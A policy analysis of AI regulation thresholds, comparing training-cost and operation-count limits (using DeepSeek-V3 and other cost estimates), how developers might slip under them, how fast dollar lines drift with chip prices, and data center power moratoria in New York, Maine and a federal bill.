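Published estimates disagree even about the cost of the final run. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues equate 10^25 operations with about $7 million, which implies $70 million for 10^26. That is half the rental figure in the table, and it matches the owner's cost only by coincidence. Heim and Koessler probably used the same estimate, since Heim worked on both reports. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, put a 10^26 run at around $100 million.

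The range widens further for developers with less suitable hardware. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that the Chinese companies it covers trained on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, at 15% to 35% utilization and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. With its formula, a run of 10^26 operations would cost from $120 million to about $560 million.

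Erben and colleagues criticize cost thresholds because nobody has standardized which items, such as talent and experiments, belong in the total, and because the estimates have wide error margins. They conclude that cost thresholds are feasible and worth considering, but probably harder to implement than operation counts and "with little upside". A law can address the first problem by defining which costs count, as New York's 2025 bill did by specifying the final run at published prices. The error margins are harder to remove. Operation counts have them too, since the two standard ways of estimating operations differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. An outsider who converts such a count into dollars still has that error and adds uncertainty about utilization and price.

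### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost is for DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800 GPUs. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The report assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, so the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours comes to $5.576 million.

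DeepSeek stated that its figure left out earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also left out salaries. DeepSeek did not pay the $2 rental rate itself, because it mostly runs its own data centers, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The figure therefore fits the narrowest definition of training cost, covering only the final run and valuing it at what someone else would have paid to rent the chips.

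The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for pre-training V3 are credible. Epoch AI estimated the number of operations from the model's design, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for pre-training. Dividing that by the reported GPU-hours gives an average speed of 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek could reach that speed without unusual efficiency because it did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI thought the reported hours were, if anything, too high.

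V3 was cheap to train because it needed few operations, even though its cost per operation was not especially low. DeepSeek's figures work out at about $16 million per 10^25 operations, more than twice the Joint Research Centre's $7 million. A regulator using the Centre's figure would have estimated the cost of V3's pre-training at $2.3 million.

Patel and colleagues, who work at SemiAnalysis, rejected $6 million as a measure of what the model had cost. They estimated that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs, and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. But DeepSeek shared this hardware with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two used it for trading, research and serving customers. If DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips, as Patel and colleagues believed, V3's official training used well under 1% of the computing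 those chips could do in a year. The $1.6 billion is almost 300 times the reported training cost mainly because it covers all the servers rather than their use for one training run.

More recent figures come from people with knowledge of DeepSeek's finances. The company spent about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) on AI infrastructure, including rented servers and purchased chips, in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* put revenue for the same seven months at about $71 million. At that rate, DeepSeek would be far below the $500 million revenue test in California and New York, despite spending more than 20 times its revenue on AI infrastructure.

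### Final runs and the research behind them

Counting only the final training runs of released models can leave out most of what a company spends on computing for research and development. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing in 2024. Only around $500 million of that went to the final runs of models it released.

Both numbers are uncertain. The total relies on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research sum already spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which makes $2 billion for research in 2024, and added the two items because it did not know how OpenAI distinguished them. For the largest final run, GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days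 at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and the high ends $1.2 billion.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since disclosed their spending on research computing to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. With OpenAI's 10%, these shares imply that total spending was roughly four to ten times the cost of the final runs, compared with Cottier and colleagues' estimate of 1.2 to 4 times. The difference arises partly because a company's research budget also pays for unreleased models and for basic research that can't be assigned to a single model.

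Denain and Wu point out that if most of this spending goes into discovering what works, a competitor who learns the answer could build a similar model for a fraction of the cost. A threshold based on total research spending might then cover the first developer but not the competitor, even if their models were equally dangerous. It would also require a rule for dividing shared research between models. The cost of the final run is a fairer basis for comparing two developers, provided that they cannot move work out of that run.

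### Closing the gaps by definition

Under a narrow definition, a developer can easily reduce the counted cost by moving work out of the final training run. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, therefore propose counting all the technical costs and computing used to develop a system. This includes preparing data, discarded branches of a run, and training any "teacher" model whose answers the new model learns from. They contrast their proposal with guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which would leave out much of this work.

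Their definition excludes staff, operations and hardware purchases. It also excludes work done solely to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data, so that developers don't cut back on safety to stay below a threshold. A developer would have to justify each such exemption in a report that others could audit. Human labor does not count but human-made training data does, and the boundary between them is unclear. A company with its own annotators might therefore report less than one that paid a contractor for the same work.

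Pistillo and Villalobos describe ways to get around thresholds based on operations. Most would also work against a dollar threshold, most obviously distillation. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less computing to match models trained in the ordinary way, and other examples suggest savings of up to about tenfold. They recommend that regulators allow for savings of up to that much. If regulators did the same with dollars, a distilled model that cost $15 million could count as $150 million. For a developer who had saved only 60%, the right figure would be about $38 million, so a uniform factor of ten would overstate it about fourfold.

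Counting the teacher's actual training cost, as Casper and colleagues suggest, is more accurate if one company trained both models. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek improved it with answers from a model in its R1 series but left that model's training out of the $5.6 million. But R1 started from V3's base model, which shows that the rule has to count a shared base model only once. The extra cost was only what DeepSeek spent turning that base into R1. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this later stage made up about 20% of R1's total computing. That would be a quarter of the computing used to pre-train V3, or $1.3 million at the same cost per operation. The true cost may have been several times higher, since reinforcement learning tends to use chips inefficiently, and failed attempts would add more. The omission matters, but it doesn't explain a gap of hundreds of millions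 of dollars.

If a developer distills a rival's model, it knows only what it paid for the answers. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. At an assumed price of five cents each, these would have cost $650,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of training Claude. A dollar measure at least includes such a purchase, whereas the buyer can't know how many operations the seller used. With a separate, lower threshold for distilled models, like the $5 million in New York's 2025 bill, the regulator doesn't need to know what the original model cost, but it still has to find out that distillation took place.

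A developer could also build a model in stages, for example by training it for $90 million and later spending $40 million to train it further. SB 1047's rule for fine-tuned models applied only if the original model was already covered, so the bill would probably have covered neither stage. Pistillo and Villalobos would add further training to the total once it exceeds 15% of the original computing, whether in one step or several. They derive the 15% from published scaling laws, by which 14.4% more computing reduces a model's error by 2%, about the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from random variation. Here the threshold would be $13.5 million, so the full $130 million would count. Ordinary fine-tuning would fall far below that threshold.

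When a developer starts from someone else's free model, Casper and colleagues would ignore what the original cost to train, because anyone can download it and the records are often poor. They make an exception for a developer's own recent releases, for example within the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it again and restart the count at zero. They leave open what to do when a free model was already above the threshold, but mention SB 1047's separate threshold for modified models as one option.

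Affiliated companies can split the spending on a model instead of splitting the training stages. Casper and colleagues treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so two partners that spent $70 million and $60 million on the same model would report $130 million. An informal arrangement could fall outside this definition. DeepSeek and High-Flyer share staff as well as chips, and either could pay for equipment that the other uses. A test based on common control, like the one accountants use to decide which companies belong in a group's accounts, would cover more of these cases than a test based on contracts.

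Discounts are easier to handle, because a formula based on market prices, like SB 1047's, doesn't depend on what the developer paid. It also covers computing that an investor or parent company provides for free.

Pistillo and Villalobos identify a loophole that no definition of training cost can close. A developer can train a smaller model and let it do more computing for each answer. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer can make up for using about 100 times less computing in training. The extra spending appears in the cost of running the model, which customers often pay.

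Casper and colleagues also want either cost or operations alone to trigger duties, where SB 1047 required a model to exceed both limits. They reason that developers can substitute one for the other, since human-written data is expensive but uses no computing, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot. This argument works only if the cost figure includes data. If the figure counts only computing at market prices, as both states' bills did, a developer can buy as much human-written data as it likes without affecting either number.

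### Who sees the spending

Outsiders rarely see what a particular model cost. Cloud providers see the most, because their bills list the type of chip, the hours and the price. But a developer that rents a cluster for a year pays the same whatever it runs there, so the bill does not separate one model from another or training from experiments. Erben and colleagues note that a provider's records give only an upper limit on the size of a customer's training run, and that a customer can split the work among several providers. Another problem for European regulators is that about three quarters of data centers are outside Europe.

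Auditors check a company's accounts for a whole year, and those accounts need not include a cost for each model. Investors see more, especially before a company lists its shares, but they still mostly see company-wide annual totals. Even with MiniMax's and Z.ai's listing documents, Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final training runs from technical information about each model. They expect listings by other AI companies to provide more data. DeepSeek is considering a listing in mainland China, according to The Jakarta Post's *DeepSeek reportedly to raise fresh capital at $74 billion valuation* (2026). A prospectus could show how much DeepSeek spends on computing each year without showing what V3 cost.

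A company that trains models on its own chips in its own data centers has no outside bill for that computing to inspect. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, installs them in its own data centers and trains its Gemini models on them. If one division charges another for their use, Google sets the price. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what TPUs cost to make, and considered the results less certain than those for chips that anyone can buy. When they left out models trained on TPUs, their estimate of annual growth in training costs rose from 2.4-fold to about 3-fold. A similar problem arises when a company owns only some of the hardware it uses. Z.ai's listing documents report what it paid outside providers for research computing, but give no separate figure for research on its own hardware.

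A regulator could partly solve this problem by using market prices. Google rents TPUs to cloud customers, so the regulator could multiply the published hourly price by the number of hours Google used for training. For a chip that nobody rents out, the regulator would have to choose a comparable chip and use its price. In either case the price would be public, but the regulator would still have to check the number of hours, and only the developer's own records show how many hours went to each model.

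An inspector would need the same records to check an operation count from the hardware side. The dollar calculation is slightly easier because it doesn't require utilization, which developers measure but outsiders have to guess. However, anyone who knows the number of parameters and tokens can also check an operation count without hardware records, by recalculating it. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates so that regulators can look for large discrepancies. To check a cost against parameters and tokens, the inspector has to convert it back into operations, as Epoch AI did for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI could do this because DeepSeek had published the parameters, tokens and GPU-hours.

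Casper and colleagues would have developers submit an itemized report that lists each activity, its cost and computing, how both were calculated, and the reason for any exemption. They acknowledge that this creates work and that sensitive information could leak. An auditor could compare the reported hours with the total available. For example, a company with 100,000 chips has 876 million GPU-hours a year to account for, and a 10^26 run on H100s would take 69 million, or about 8%. The company could not easily omit a run of that size, but it could more easily record it as a series of experiments, which make up most of the research computing at the companies studied so far. It would have an incentive to do this if the definition of training cost counted only the final run.

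## How quickly does a dollar line lose its meaning?

A $100 million line would cover different models from one year to the next, even if a law defined training cost precisely and an auditor could check every GPU-hour. Inflation lowers the real value of $100 million, so the line gradually reaches smaller companies. But computing also gets cheaper, so the same sum buys more operations and larger training runs stay below the line.

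The number of operations that the line buys after t years is:

operations = (line × inflation adjustment) ÷ price per operation in year t

The inflation adjustment is 1 if the law never changes the sum, and 1.03^t if the sum rises by 3% a year. The price is in that year's dollars, so it already includes any effect of inflation on chips, wages and electricity.

If a dollar buys 1.35 times as many operations each year as the year before, roughly in line with older estimates for AI hardware, then after five years it buys about 4.5 times as many (1.35^5). A $100 million line that starts at 7.2 × 10^25 operations, based on H100 chips at $2 an hour, would then allow 3.2 × 10^26. If the line also rises with 3% annual inflation, it reaches $116 million and allows 3.7 × 10^26 operations, 5.2 times as many as at the start.

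Raising the line with consumer prices, as SB 1047 would have done, therefore adds only slightly to the drift. Over the five years in the example, inflation raises the line by 16%, while the amount of computing a dollar buys more than quadruples.

### How fast computing gets cheaper

Epoch AI now estimates a faster decline than the older figure of 1.35 implies. It divides the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money buyers spent on them, using data on 24 types of chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The amount of computing that a dollar buys grew by about 49% a year after adjustment for inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, and by 45% a year in ordinary dollars. At the ordinary-dollar rate, a fixed line would buy 6.4 times as many operations after five years, while at the inflation-adjusted rate, a line that rises with consumer prices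 would buy 7.3 times as many.

Price-performance grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. A dollar line set in early 2023 would have represented nearly the same amount of computing for 18 months, then about twice as much a year later.

The average also depends on how one draws the trend. Epoch AI's figures for the first and last quarters differ by a factor of 2.5, or about 40% a year, not much above the older estimate. A longer comparison supports the higher rate. The GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, or 49% more each year for nine years. *Trends in AI*, a set of Epoch AI estimates updated in November 2026, allows another rough check. The operations used to train leading language models have grown fivefold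 a year and training costs 3.5-fold, which implies about 43% more operations per dollar each year. Anything from 35% to 50% seems defensible as a long-run average.

These rates apply less clearly to a law that values computing at rental prices. Epoch AI uses the price of the chip, whereas rent also covers the rest of the server, the building, electricity and the cloud company's profit, which can grow when chips are scarce. The rates could also be too low for a law that counts all operations alike, because Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. Under such a law, the gain from switching to 8-bit arithmetic would come on top of the trend.

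### The crossover price

SB 1047 covered a model only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so the drift would have affected coverage only once computing cost less than $1 per 10^18 operations ($100 million divided by 10^26). Below that price, the dollar line is the stricter condition.

An H100 at 40% utilization completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so its crossover price is about $1.44 per GPU-hour. Faster chips have a higher crossover price because they complete more operations in an hour. The table compares four cases with two sets of rental prices: SemiAnalysis's composite index and the medians of on-demand prices that Sarı collected from cloud companies' listings for *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

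| Chip and arithmetic | Crossover price | SemiAnalysis, early 2026 | Sarı, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | $1.44 | $2.82 | $3.92 |
| H100, 8-bit | $2.88 | $2.82 | $3.92 |
| B200, 16-bit | $3.24 | $3.68 | $7.99 |
| B200, 8-bit | $6.48 | $3.68 | $7.99 |

At the early 2026 prices, the dollar line would already have been the stricter test for 8-bit training, by a wide margin on the B200 and by six cents on the H100. The operation count would have been stricter in all four cases at the November prices. The two surveys use different methods, so B200 rents may not have doubled in between. But SB 1047 left the choice of prices open, so a developer training a model just above 10^26 operations could have been covered or exempt depending on which survey it used.

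If the H100's hourly price started at $2 and fell steadily by a factor of 1.35 a year, it would reach the 16-bit crossover price in about 13 months. The market came close in late 2025. By SemiAnalysis's figures, about a quarter of October's one-year contracts were cheaper than $1.45 an hour. Those contracts alone would not have exempted any developer under SB 1047, which used average prices. Higher utilization could have, if the developer calculated its cost from the GPU-hours it actually used. At 50% utilization the crossover price is $1.80, and a run of 10^26 operations at October's typical price of $1.70 would have cost $94 million.

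### Rental prices since 2023

Actual rents have not followed a smooth curve. The next table shows SemiAnalysis's rental prices for the H100. The last two columns are calculated from the midpoint of each contract range, assuming 40% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Operations for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | n/a | $2.70–3.40 | $212 million | 4.7 × 10^25 |
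| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 | $194 million | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 | $135 million | 7.4 × 10^25 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | $118 million | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 | $163 million | 6.1 × 10^25 |
| April 2026 | n/a | $2.10–2.70 | $167 million | 6.0 × 10^25 |

Until October 2025, the contract price of an H100 fell by a factor of about 1.26 a year. This was slower than Epoch AI's trend, which also includes the gain from moving to better chips. Over the next five months, the H100 price rose, reversing almost half of its earlier fall. If it had fallen steadily by a factor of 1.35 a year, it would have been about $1.50 in March 2026, but it was $2.35.

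The shortage of memory chips was one cause of this increase, though demand came first. According to SemiAnalysis, most of the market had expected H100 rents to drop as Blackwell chips arrived, but demand held firm in late 2025 and then surged, largely because of AI agents and image and video generators. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some cloud companies then expected lower returns and delayed or abandoned new installations, which held back supply as demand grew. AI laboratories also renewed their contracts for older chips, so those chips did not return to the market. SemiAnalysis does not estimate how much each cause contributed.

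When rents rise, smaller runs cross a line that depends on cost alone. A run of 7 × 10^25 operations cost $83 million at the typical contract price of October 2025 and $114 million at that of March 2026. If two developers had trained identical models on those dates, a $100 million line would have covered only the second. SB 1047's combined test would have covered neither, since both runs were below 10^26 operations. Its operation count keeps small runs from being covered when prices rise, but large runs can still fall below the cost line when prices drop.

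Rents still seem to have been high in late 2026. Sarı's median for reserved H100s, which a customer books for a fixed term, was $3.26 in November, near the top of SemiAnalysis's range for 2023. Posted prices for the newest group of chips had risen from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45. Part of that increase comes from the addition of the B300, which came out after 2024, to the group. Posted prices also leave out negotiated contracts, and SemiAnalysis warns that they often lag contract prices.

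The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, from early December, suggests, based on conversations with brokers, that some AI startups had committed to more servers than they could use. If they all try to sublet at once, rents could fall quickly, and a training run at the dollar threshold would start to buy more operations again.

### What the line is for

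Whether drift is a fault depends on the purpose of the line. If the purpose is to track danger, the dollar amount should fall. At Epoch AI's rate of 45% a year, a $100 million line would have to drop to $33 million after three years to keep covering runs of the same size, and further as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a danger threshold, which no price index can take into account. Tests may show that models of a certain size pose little risk, or society may get better at withstanding attacks and accidents.

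A line meant to spare small companies should keep a steady real value, so linking it to consumer prices is correct for that purpose. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed operation count applies to more developers with modest budgets, which Heim and Koessler count as a reason to raise it. A dollar line automatically allows more operations as computing gets cheaper. This drift makes it a bad measure of danger, but it is also part of what the startups' defenders wanted.

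Legislators who want to cover only the few largest developers need a line that rises with frontier spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so a line that starts at $100 million would have to pass $4 billion after three years. The table starts each line at $100 million and H100 rents at $2 an hour, and uses 3% inflation and the 45% rate.

| Purpose | Yearly change in the line | Line after three years | Operations it buys |
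|---|---|---|---|
| Cover runs of the same size | Divide by 1.45 | $33 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Exempt small companies | Multiply by 1.03 | $109 million | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Cover only the largest developers | Multiply by 3.5 | $4.3 billion | 9.4 × 10^27 |

After only three years, the highest dollar line is 130 times the lowest. A law meant to both limit danger and spare small companies needs at least two thresholds. SB 1047 had two, but it required a model to exceed both, so sparing small companies took priority whenever the aims conflicted. That may be acceptable if the consequence is paperwork. But the only reason for a halt is danger, so a cost line that triggers one should fall over time.

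### Linking the line to the price of computing

The most direct way to stop the drift is to adjust the dollar line each year in proportion to the price of an operation. The 38% rise in contract prices between October 2025 and March 2026 would have raised a $100 million line to $138 million, and the run of 7 × 10^25 operations would have stayed below it. If prices fell at a normal rate, a $100 million line would drop to $69 million after a year.

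But indexing the dollar line this way keeps the number of operations constant, so the line becomes an operation count expressed in dollars, with any errors in the price index added. It makes sense mainly where the law needs a dollar figure anyway, for example to set fines.

A regulator would also need a price that everyone accepts. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) describes a market in which two companies could rent identical capacity at very different rates without knowing it. CME Group (2026), a large American exchange operator, announced plans for futures on H100 and B200 rents, pending regulatory review. These contracts, which let buyers and sellers fix a price in advance, would settle against indexes from the research firm Silicon Data. Developers could use the futures prices for later months to estimate where an indexed line would stand the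 following year.

The measured change in price depends on the index. Over five months, SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price rose 38% while its composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite gives the biggest cloud companies more weight and includes posted prices, which can stay flat for months. In a shortage, developers may be unable to rent chips at the posted price. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February, and in November only 30% of the H100 offers in Sarı's catalog were marked as available. Offers for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, ranged from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour.

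An index for a single chip also becomes inaccurate as developers move to better chips. In early 2026, 10^18 operations cost $1.96 on an H100 and $1.14 on a B200 at SemiAnalysis's composite prices, so a line that followed the H100 would have been over 70% too high for a developer using B200s. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) describes an index that addresses this by converting several Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend 910B into a standard unit equal to one H100, then giving a daily price per unit. It covers only rentals in China, and someone still has to decide how many H100s each chip counts as, but a regulator could build a similar index from local prices.

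The price of finished AI services is easier to look up but would be a poor substitute. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents and the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, moved in opposite directions during 2026.

### Scheduled review

Officials could instead reset the number at fixed intervals. The AI Act already provides for the Commission to update its operation threshold as technology develops. Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold in between. Unlike a formula, a review can take account of test results and new threats.

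A dollar line that is updated only by periodic review goes out of date between reviews. With price-performance growing at 45% a year, the same dollar figure buys 2.1 times as much computation after two years and 6.4 times as much after five. Reviewing the line every two years would keep this drift to about the size of the error in a cost estimate, but a five-year cycle would be much too slow. The reviewers would also need the power to change the dollar figure, which SB 1047 did not give its agency, and they could expect heavy lobbying each time they used it.

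### A line relative to the largest run

The third remedy is to define the line as a fraction of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) tested this idea for operations. It projected the total computing available for AI, assumed that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above various thresholds. In its median forecast, the number of models above 10^25 operations grows from about 30 in April 2025 to 165 by the end of 2028, and the number above 10^26 grows from 2 to 81. But the median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

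The count stays steady because faster growth in computing increases the size of the largest run and its competitors together. The count changes with the number of developers who can compete at the top. If the largest run uses half of a year's computing for training released models, at most two developers can train at that scale, whereas up to 20 can if it uses 5%. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the frontier, and their database leaves out some smaller models, so the true number could be higher than their median.

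A dollar threshold could be set at a tenth of the cost of the most expensive training run. This would suit Erben and colleagues, who think a threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models because tracking a fixed level of ability gets harder as algorithms improve. However, if the regulator values that run and the one being assessed at the same price per operation, the price cancels out and the rule again compares only the number of operations. Using different prices for the two runs would bring back the disputes over chips and contracts.

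A relative line also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest run. Companies often keep this secret, so they would have to report it in confidence. A model could drop below the line because a competitor had trained one ten times larger, even though the older model was as dangerous as before. Under a halt, nobody could lawfully train a larger model, so the line would stay at a tenth of the last record, and better algorithms would gradually let developers build more capable models beneath it.

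## Which power limits exist or have been proposed, and what do they halt?

A limit in megawatts avoids the disputes over chip prices that a limit in dollars causes. In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause permits for large data centers, those that can draw 50 megawatts or more, and the pause is already delaying construction. Other states and members of Congress have proposed similar limits. Nearly all of these limits would stop companies from building new data centers but not from training models in existing ones.

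The last two limits in the table use the speed of the chips instead of megawatts. Their power equivalents assume H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Measure | Level | Quantity measured | Action stopped | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Executive Order 62 | 50 MW or more | Power the site uses or can use | State environmental permits for building or expanding | Electricity bills, grid, water | In force |
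| New York's Responsible Data Center Development Act | 20 MW or more | Peak demand | Siting, building or opening a data center, for one year | Electricity bills, grid, water | Passed, not signed |
| Maine LD 307 | 20 MW or more | Electrical load | Applications to state and local agencies, until November 2027 | Electricity bills, environment | Vetoed |
| Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Any site used for AI "at scale", or over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | Rated capacity or peak load | Building and upgrading | AI risk, jobs, bills, environment | In committee |
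| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 140 MW) | Peak speed of a cluster | Nothing; owners had to report | AI risk, national security | Revoked |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | 16 H100-equivalents (about 22 kW) | Combined speed of the chips | Keeping chips in an unmonitored facility | AI risk | Proposal |

### New York's pause

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. It requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a large data center, unless it had already judged them complete. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits among those affected. Towns can still decide on zoning and local permits, but a project that also needs one of the affected state permits has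 to wait.

The order applies to sites that "consume or can consume 50 megawatts of energy or more", according to *New York State E.O. 62*, a section-by-section summary by the newsletter ISOC LIVE. That includes a site of exactly 50 megawatts, although the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) puts the line at "over" 50. Because the order covers what a site can consume, a developer can't avoid it by promising to leave half of a 90-megawatt building empty. The wording refers to "energy", although megawatts measure power. It is also unclear which power counts. The summary applies the figure to servers and related equipment, which suggests IT power, while the law firms apply it to the data center as a whole. In an efficient building the two readings differ by about a tenth.

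Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported a delay of up to one year, roughly what Hochul expects. But the order has no fixed deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes. It lasts until the Department of Public Service completes a statewide environmental review. In September, the state's utility regulator had only drafted what the review should cover, according to the local news article *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026).

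Hochul's reasons mostly concern the effects of data centers rather than what AI models can do. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 megawatts of data centers to the state's grid, more than 8,000 of which joined the queue in 2025. The order mentions the strain on water supplies, local noise and air quality, and the risk that other customers will have to pay for power lines that utilities build for data centers that never open. Megawatts are a natural unit for these purposes because most of the harm comes from the electricity itself and from cooling the machines.

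The same purposes explain why the order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. These exemptions would make little sense in a rule about dangerous AI. The drafters probably had universities and public laboratories in mind, and they name the state's academic Empire AI consortium. But the summary doesn't limit "research" to nonprofit work, so an AI company could try to argue that a site used only for training experimental models is a research facility. The argument would be much weaker for a site that serves a chatbot to customers.

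The legislature had already gone further on June 4, when it passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act. The act defines a large data center as one with peak demand of at least 20 megawatts and places some duties on sites as small as 1 or 5 megawatts. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center in Albany, describes what appears to be the same measure, under other bill numbers, as a one-year pause on siting, building or opening new data centers. DLA Piper notes that the act would spare projects already under construction, whereas under the governor's order all that matters is whether the permit application was complete.

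Hochul had not signed the act by December 2, when it was still on its way to her desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*). *Gonzalez renews data center bill push* (2026) reports that state senator Kristen Gonzalez urged her to sign it after the November elections.

The choice between 20 and 50 megawatts is disputed, but it matters little for large projects. The five that the Rockefeller Institute describes in most detail range from 180 megawatts in Albany to 635 near Massena, so either threshold would cover all of them. The lower threshold would mainly add medium-sized sites, many of which have nothing to do with AI.

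### Maine and the other states

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a moratorium. Until November 1, 2027, the bill, LD 307, would have barred state and local agencies from accepting applications for new data centers with loads of at least 20 megawatts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026.

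Mills agreed with the idea of a pause but objected that the bill made no exception for a $550 million data center at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, which had lost hundreds of jobs when the mill closed. She wrote in the Office of the Governor's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* that the project would reuse the mill's buildings, water and electrical equipment and so avoid the harms that worried the legislature. Lawmakers let the veto stand, and Mills set up an advisory council to study data centers. The company behind the project later pulled out, according to The Real News Network's *In a divided country, US residents agree on one thing*.

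By June 2026, the Rockefeller Institute counted 14 states that had considered a moratorium. Their size limits had little in common:

- 1 MW in Virginia
- 5 MW in South Carolina
- 20 MW in Maine and New York
- 25 MW in Pennsylvania
- 50 MW in South Dakota
- 100 MW in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin
- no stated size in Georgia, Maryland, Michigan and New Hampshire

The hundredfold range in the states' power limits is easier to understand if the bills target local effects than if they all aim to stop the same kind of AI training. A load that strains a rural substation may be trivial near a big city. The Rockefeller Institute found that concerns about energy and water use, noise and air pollution were behind the bills.

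Wisconsin's bill would prohibit data centers from operating until they met certain conditions, and the Rockefeller Institute reads it as applying to existing sites. The other bills mostly concern new construction.

### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on June 24. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows no action on either bill after its referral to committee.

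The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* is the only one of these construction limits that rests largely on the dangers of AI itself. The bill's findings quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. They also quote the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, whereas the bill would stop companies from building data centers.

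Under the bill, a site is an AI data center if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers any site "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". It sets no minimum size, and the bill does not define "at scale", so a builder with a small cluster could not be sure whether it applied. The second covers a site with a rated capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts that can also either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

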